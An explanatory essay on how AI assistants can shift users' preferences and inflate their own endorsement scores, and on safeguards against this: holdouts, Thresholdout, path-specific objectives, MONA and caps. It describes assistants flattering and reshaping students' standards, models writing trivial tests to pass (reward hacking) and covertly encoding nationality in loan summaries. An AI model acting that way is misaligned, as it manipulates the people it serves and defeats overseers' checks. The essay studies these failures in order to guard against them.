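The philosopher Jon Elster looks at how a change in preference came about. His 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A person with an *adaptive preference* has stopped wanting something because she can't have it, through a process she neither chose nor noticed. Elster contrasts this with deliberately reshaping one's desires and with learning from experience. One sign of learning is that the old wish doesn't return when the option becomes available again. On this view, Ruth has grown if she gave statistics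 a fair try and found that it bored her. If she gave up because the assistant never taught her well enough to succeed, her new preference is adaptive. To test this, the developer could offer her good teaching and enough time, then see whether she wants to run the analysis.

Adapting to limits isn't always a mistake. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that many patients lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment, which resembles sour grapes. Yet people with disabilities also report a much better quality of life than others expect, which *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* discusses as the "disability paradox". They may have lowered their standards, or they may know something about living well with a disability that other people don't. Topp and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether response shifts are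 errors or a desirable way of adapting to illness.

### Which Ruth should decide

Ruth may not have been able to judge the change in advance. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they couldn't otherwise know and also change what they care about. Someone facing such a choice can't just predict how much she will like the result, because she doesn't yet know what it is like and her values will have changed by the time she judges it. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover who she will become. If interviewing patients was such an experience for Ruth, neither her first-day goals nor her later gladness settles whether the change benefited her. But she had agreed only to learn statistics, not to discover who she might become, and that counts against the assistant.

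In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person decide anyway by weighing what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose Ruth's day-1 self rates her current life 2 out of 10, and her day-30 self rates it 9. If she had stuck with statistics, her day-1 self would have rated the result 8 and her day-30 self 6.

| Weight on the day-1 self | Interviews | Statistics |
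|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.25 | 6.5 |

The answer changes when the earlier self's weight exceeds one third, and Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to choose the weights. His theory is also about a person's own decisions, whereas an assistant that helps produce the later self can raise that self's rating from 6 to 9. A developer who used the formula as a reward would therefore recreate the incentive to tamper.

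The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also appeals to people's own views. He and Richard Thaler defend *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, provided they make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a 2018 article, Sunstein says this condition gives clear answers when people already know what they want, or when they want help with self-control. It doesn't give clear answers when the nudge itself shapes the later preference, or when people would be content with several outcomes. In those cases, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when required to choose actively. Ruth's day-1 goal was clear, so the assistant should have helped her pursue it. If she would have been equally glad to become a good statistician, her gladness on day 30 can't justify steering her to interviews.

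The economist Robert Sugden objects that Sunstein has no good reason to assume that each person has a consistent set of true preferences that would appear if their errors were removed. People often want different things in different contexts, so a designer who claims to serve their true preferences may really be choosing for them. Sugden would rather give people opportunities and let them change their minds. He would probably care more about whether Ruth could still get good statistics teaching whenever she wanted it than about which of her judgments was right. But his approach gives the developer little help when every reply from the assistant influences which opportunities she notices.

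### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin would ask Ruth which preferences she wants to have. These are her *meta-preferences*, or preferences about her own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and wish she liked it. Meta-preferences also cover how preferences change. Most people welcome changes that come from learning and experience, but object when someone else changes their preferences without permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore want a recommender to warn users how its content may change them and ask for their consent, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers about what a film contains.

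If Ruth had said on day 1 that she hoped to find out which part of psychology suited her, the change would respect her wishes. If she had said, "Don't let me talk myself out of statistics," the assistant would have worked against her wishes, even if she is glad of the change now. Including which changes a student would welcome therefore makes the record of first-day goals more useful. The record helps less if Ruth had never thought about such a change, and she could hardly have consented to an effect that the developer didn't foresee.

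Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences but accept that they can change. A recommender might even change a user's meta-preferences first, so that later changes to her preferences look legitimate, though Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy this would be. Carroll and colleagues give an example of the kind of conflict that results. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging better habits, and eventually she eats fast food happily and without guilt. This goes against her original meta-preference, but by the end she may no longer have it.

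### What would have happened anyway

Ruth might have lost interest in statistics without the assistant, since many students do. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use changes that would have happened anyway as a baseline. Ideally, these *natural preference shifts* would be the changes that occur when someone can see all the available content and has full control over how her preferences develop. Because nobody can observe that, they approximate it with a recommender that picks items at random. They treat preferences that stay close to this baseline, or to the user's initial preferences, as safe and flag larger departures as potentially unwanted.

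An experiment tested the idea on simulated users. One recommender used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time, and another was also rewarded for choosing items that suited the user's initial and natural preferences.

| How the researchers valued the chosen items | Engagement only | With safe-shift terms |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences users ended up with at each step | 7.49 | 5.28 |
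| By users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, and badly on the other two measures. The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement, and they don't claim that real users would respond the same way.

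The study assistant's developer could compare students who have the assistant with a randomly chosen group on a waiting list, since replies picked at random would make no sense as a baseline. Suppose 20% of psychology students on the list lose interest in statistics within a month, compared with 45% of those with the assistant. Then the assistant changed the minds of at least 25 in every hundred students who had it. The comparison shows that the assistant is causing a change that deserves a closer look, though it can't show whether Ruth is one of the students affected.

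Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind natural shifts promising but the execution lacking, because some users welcome the changes a recommender causes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their approach would penalize some safe policies. The objection is stronger for a study assistant than for a news feed, since students sign up to change. If the assistant had turned 25 bored students in every hundred into keen statisticians, the baseline would flag that too. The developer would then have to ask those students what they had wanted, test what they could do, and look at how the assistant had persuaded them.

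## Safeguards and how each can fail

Once a developer uses a check to decide which versions to release, the check becomes another score to optimize. A safeguard therefore has to keep working after people start using it to make decisions. The evidence for the safeguards below comes mostly from synthetic data, simulations and automated tests. None of it comes from training an assistant on surveys that users answered weeks later.

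### Keeping some measures out of reach

The simplest protection is a holdout measure, which never affects training or releases. The study assistant's developer could write 24 survey questions, use 12 to judge versions, and have an analyst outside the product team keep the answers to the other 12. If the assistant has only learned to make students say they are "glad they relied on it", answers to that question will improve more than answers to the hidden ones. To keep the form short, each student might get four questions at random. Only a sixth of respondents would then answer any one question, so the developer would need six times as many respondents for the same precision.

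Rotating the questions makes it harder to tune a version of the assistant to particular wording. Each new question should run alongside the old one for a while, so that the effect of new wording isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant. Rotation doesn't help if the assistant has made students fonder of it, because they will answer both old and new questions more favorably. Exam results are a better holdout in that case, although they cost more to collect and cover only what the exam tests.

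The developer can also give a random 5% of new students the old version for a year. A/B tests usually compare each version with the one before, so they can miss slow changes. If each of twelve monthly updates lowers the grade that students would be content with by half a point, no single test is likely to detect it. But by the end of the year, students with the newest version would accept a grade six points lower than students with the old one would. In similar long comparisons at Facebook and YouTube, some early results later reversed.

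Students with the old version miss a year of real improvements. The comparison also includes everything else that changed during the year, so a much more capable model could hide the effects of a worse reward. If frustrated students abandon the old version, the developer has to follow up with them, or the comparison will suffer from survivorship bias.

### How repeated decisions wear out a holdout

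Suppose a bad version has a 5% chance of passing a holdout check by luck. If the team revises and retests after each failure, and every revision is equally bad, there is a 64% chance that one will pass within 20 tries. The team can therefore select a version that passed by luck, even if it never trains on the holdout.

Reusing a holdout set is more dangerous when each attempt builds on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with made-up data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a simulated coin toss, and put half in a training set and half in a holdout set. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined 500 of the strongest into a rule for predicting labels. The rule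 appeared over 63% accurate on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%. A developer could make the same mistake by searching old transcripts for features that predict exam success and checking thousands of them against the same students.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows roughly how fast this happens. If an analyst fixes $k$ questions in advance, the error from testing them all on the same $n$ cases grows only as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If each question depends on earlier answers, the guaranteed limit on the error is no longer useful once $k$ reaches $n$. A team that released a version every five hours, as Cursor does, and checked each one against the same 400 answers would reach that point in about 12 weeks.

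Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits what the analyst learns from the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a figure calculated from the training data.
2. If the holdout data give roughly the same figure, the algorithm only confirms that they do.
3. If they don't, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

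This stopped the simulated analyst from overfitting to the holdout. A large holdout can be used to answer an enormous number of questions this way, as long as few of them reveal a mismatch. However, the results are less precise. In the experiment, the reported accuracy could be wrong by up to 4 percentage points, which is too much error for a developer looking for a difference of 2 points.

Reusing test data has often done less damage in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where teams repeatedly test their predictions on one set of data before a separate set determines the final ranking. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports a similar result for two well-known image-recognition tests. Models generally did worse on newly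 collected images, but those that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. However, these tests contain thousands of images, so they can withstand more reuse than 400 survey answers can.

A survey can also avoid reuse altogether, because new students sign up every month. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the cost of collecting a fresh sample for each of $T$ decisions. To have probability $1-\delta$ that every result is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, a developer needs a total of

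$$\frac{T\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

answers. For twelve decisions, a margin of 2 points and 95% confidence, that is about 93,000.

Fresh samples and Thresholdout protect only against results that are due to chance. If an assistant flatters students, a new sample of them will still say they are glad. Once a developer has used a measure to decide several releases, it needs another held-out measure with different weaknesses.

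### How many answers it takes

Even an unused measure will miss a change if too few people answer. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule of thumb for the number of answers per version is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the typical endorsement rate and $d$ is the difference. To detect a 2-point difference near 61% endorsement, the developer needs $16 \times 0.61 \times 0.39 / 0.02^2$, or about 9,500 answers per version. If 40% of students respond, that means surveying almost 24,000 students per version.

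Even with a large sample, the overall score can hide a large change among a few people. Suppose the assistant learns to soothe the 2% of students who depend on it most, and endorsement among them rises from 20% to 90%. The overall score rises by only 0.02 × 70 = 1.4 points. The developer would need about 19,400 answers per version to detect this increase, and would then probably mistake it for a small success.

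Among that 2% of students, the change is so large that about ten answers per version would reveal it. A random survey of about 500 respondents per version would include about ten of them. Measuring the right subgroup therefore takes almost 40 times fewer answers than measuring the average.

The developer may not know which users to measure. The assistants that Williams and colleagues trained could identify their targets by a clue as arbitrary as a preference for red. The developer could compare 100 groups of students, defined by past grades, hours of use or phrases in their first message, but about five groups would show a difference by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold. A threshold strict enough to prevent that requires about 2.4 times as many answers from each group, and the targeted group may not be among the 100. A jump from 20% to 90% also isn't proof of harm, because the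 new version may have started helping its weakest students. The developer has to look at their exam results and conversations to find out.

### Who evaluates the assistant

A company that sells an assistant has an interest in good results, so it may choose easy questions or explain away bad answers. An outside evaluator helps only if it controls enough of the process. If the company still chooses the questions, it can pick easy ones. If it holds the data and shares only averages, the evaluator can't look for the 2%. An evaluator who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and one who needs permission to publish may never report a bad result. Independence also has drawbacks, because outsiders need time and users' consent to read private conversations.

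OpenAI's sycophantic update shows why the power to stop a release matters, since the testers who had doubts about it couldn't stop it. OpenAI later planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteer users could give direct feedback. But volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic, and OpenAI would still decide whether to release the update.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Those commitments arose from a debate about slowing the development of the most powerful AI. Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities don't necessarily see user surveys, so the commitments would guard against a misleading endorsement score only if they also covered data on users' wellbeing.

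An assistant can win over evaluators as well as users. Reviewers may get used to a product's style, and an automated judge has fixed preferences that training can exploit, as it did in experiments by Wang and colleagues. Repeatedly releasing the versions that an evaluator rates highest can have a similar effect. Changing evaluators periodically reduces the risk but makes results harder to compare.

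### A test that asks no users

One way to keep an assistant from influencing users' answers is not to ask users anything. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistants support people's ability to shape their own futures. They had a language model write 3,000 messages from imaginary users to test six kinds of assistant behaviour, such as correcting misinformation and encouraging learning. Another model scored each assistant's replies out of ten, subtracting points for faults on a list.

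In one test, a statistics student wants to understand why adjusted R-squared, a measure of how well a regression fits, keeps falling as they add variables. The student asks for guidance but not a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions, suggested an experiment and scored ten. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, explained the answer and scored zero. The 20 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 30.5% for encouraging learning.

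An assistant can't raise its score on this benchmark by changing what users think of it or by driving critics away. But the benchmark measures only single replies, and Sturgeon and colleagues expect many effects on human agency to be too subtle and long-term for it to capture. They also acknowledge that some users would reasonably prefer an assistant with a lower score. For example, someone who knows her request is ambiguous may still want a quick answer instead of a clarifying question.

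To check the automated marks, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the model's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58 overall but only 0.29 for encouraging learning. Individual people agreed less with the average of the others, at 0.32 overall, so some of the disagreement comes from the concept being marked.

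Good scores can also be fragile. The assistant that was best at asking clarifying questions did worse after almost any addition to the user's message, including a word limit. Because the questions and scoring code are public, a developer could also train an assistant to score well without making it more helpful to students.

### Rewarding help but not influence

A developer can try to remove the assistant's incentive to influence users, instead of checking the assistant afterwards. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world *delicate* if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The standards by which a student judges her month are an example. A *path-specific objective* rewards the assistant only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

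For the study assistant, the developer would predict how the student's standards would have developed with some default version. The reward would be the answer she would give if she knew what she actually learned but judged by those default standards. In the A/B test from the discussion of formal models, honest coaching scored 62% and the version that shaped judgments scored 75%. If students judge both by the standards they have after honest coaching, the second version scores only 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%, which is below honest coaching's 62%.

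The method removes the incentive to change the delicate part, but the system can still take advantage of changes that happen anyway. In a toy example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It can earn 10 by pushing a person off the short path into a river, or 1 by going the long way. With the path-specific objective, the agent goes the long way, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, the assistant would gain nothing by lowering a student's standards, but if she lowered them herself, it might get away with worse teaching.

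Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. This slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still changed, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. A student's standards may not be stable in this sense if the student talks to the assistant every day.

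The developer also can't observe the standards a student would have had with a different assistant. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effect the method needs, so the developer has to simulate students or make further assumptions. Someone must then decide what counts as delicate. If the developer includes students' standards but leaves out their beliefs about their progress, the assistant can still gain by exaggerating that progress.

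### Rewarding forecasts instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans that take many steps to pay off. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is *myopic* because it adjusts each action using only the reward for that action:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A.$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The forecast must not depend on what happens later. For the study assistant, a tutor could read each session and score how useful it is likely to be, before anyone knows the student's exam result or her answer on day 30. A remark in week one would then receive no reward for making her easier to please in week four, unless the tutor approved of the remark itself.

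The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on two language-model tasks and one simple grid world. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then earned points for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed those tests but did badly on the researchers' own. With MONA, the model earned a lower reward in training but wrote better programs.

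In another task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject the application. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to covertly signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten version, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English woman than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decisions.

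MONA doesn't help when a single reply earns an undeserved reward. If the tutor likes a flattering message, training will still encourage it, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say MONA can't solve this kind of sycophancy. MONA also prevents the assistant from learning good teaching methods that the tutor doesn't recognize. In January 2025, the researchers thought systems of the time didn't need MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

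### Forecasts or hindsight?

MONA and RLHS, the hindsight method that trained shopping advisers to be more truthful, differ on whether outcomes should affect the reward. Liang and colleagues want evaluators to learn the outcome before rating an assistant, because an assistant can distort their expectations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues want to keep outcomes out of the reward, because an assistant could otherwise learn to produce good-looking outcomes in ways no one understands. They discuss RLHS and argue that, for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to use forecasts and find other ways to catch individual replies that mislead users.

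The loan task gives them some support. A further experiment replaced the forecast with the result of letting a fixed model make the loan decision. Training still optimized only the summary, but the model again learned to hide nationality in it, because the summary's tone influenced the fixed model's decision. A day-30 survey is similar, with the student in place of the fixed model. The assistant influences her, and her answer becomes the assistant's reward. So training on one conversation at a time isn't MONA if the reward model learned from day-30 answers, because its forecasts depend on outcomes that earlier versions of the assistant influenced.

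Each approach has a different weakness:

| What the assistant does | Tutor forecasts the value of each session | Student rates the month after her exam |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely promises a good grade | Penalized if the tutor notices | Penalized when she gets her grade |
| Lowers her standards over many sessions | No reward for the long-term effect | Rewarded |
| Teaches well in a way that looks odd | Probably penalized | Rewarded if she sees that it helped |

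RLHS and MONA partly address different judges. In RLHS, the people who give immediate ratings have just talked to the assistant, whereas MONA's overseer could be an expert who never talks to it. The papers still disagree about whether observed outcomes should be part of the reward. The answer depends on whether an assistant is more likely to fool a judge within one reply or to learn a harmful strategy that spans many replies. Hindsight looks better for an assistant that forgets each conversation, but if the assistant remembers a student for months, forecasts look better. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same task.

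A developer could also train the assistant on tutors' forecasts and hold out exam results and students' later answers. The developer could then use those outcomes to check the forecasts without directly rewarding the assistant for the outcomes. But if the developer repeatedly corrected the tutors to match students' later answers, those answers would indirectly become part of the reward.

### Caps and conflicting measures

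Developers can also cap how much endorsement counts. Suppose the developer adds each version's endorsement score to its pass rate on an unaided test. The reassuring version wins with 75 + 50 = 125, against 62 + 60 = 122 for honest coaching. If endorsement above 65% earns no extra points, the reassuring version's total drops to 115 and honest coaching wins.

The cap doesn't discourage flattery that raises endorsement from 50% to 65%. Once every version reaches 65%, the developer also loses a way to tell which one students prefer, even if one has helped them much more.

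Combining measures works best when no single trick raises all of them. Flattery raises endorsement but not exam results, while endless drilling may raise exam results but bore students. The developer could therefore reject any version that does worse on either measure. Each extra measure brings more false alarms, though. If a harmless version has a 5% chance of looking worse on each of ten independent measures, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time. Combining endorsement and exams can also fail if the weakest students quit, because both scores then rise among those who remain.

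### Which safeguards cover which routes

A good safeguard should let the score rise when students benefit more, but expose or prevent a rise that occurs because students' judgments changed or different people responded.

| Safeguard | More benefit | Changed judgment | Changed respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or rotating questions | Weak evidence | Catches influence limited to familiar questions | No protection |
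| Exam results from a random sample of everyone who signed up | Confirms what the exam covers | Shows that endorsement rose without more learning | Covered if nearly everyone takes the exam |
| Group kept on an old version | Confirms it if the developer also measures outcomes | Can reveal slow changes in standards | Covered only if the developer follows up leavers |
| Outside tests with simulated users | Measure behaviour, not benefit | Can catch some flattery and manipulation | No respondents to lose |
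| Path-specific objective | Still rewarded | Removes the incentive if the model of the student is right | Covered only if the developer treats quitting and responding as delicate too |
| MONA with tutors' forecasts | Rewarded if tutors recognize it | Removes the incentive for long plans, but not for flattery that tutors like | Reward doesn't depend on who answers the survey |
| Cap on endorsement | Reward stops at the cap | Limits the gain | Limits the gain |

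Hidden questions do little about missing students, and MONA does nothing about a tutor who likes flattery. Exam results from a random sample of everyone who signed up would help with both problems, as long as the developer doesn't also train on them.
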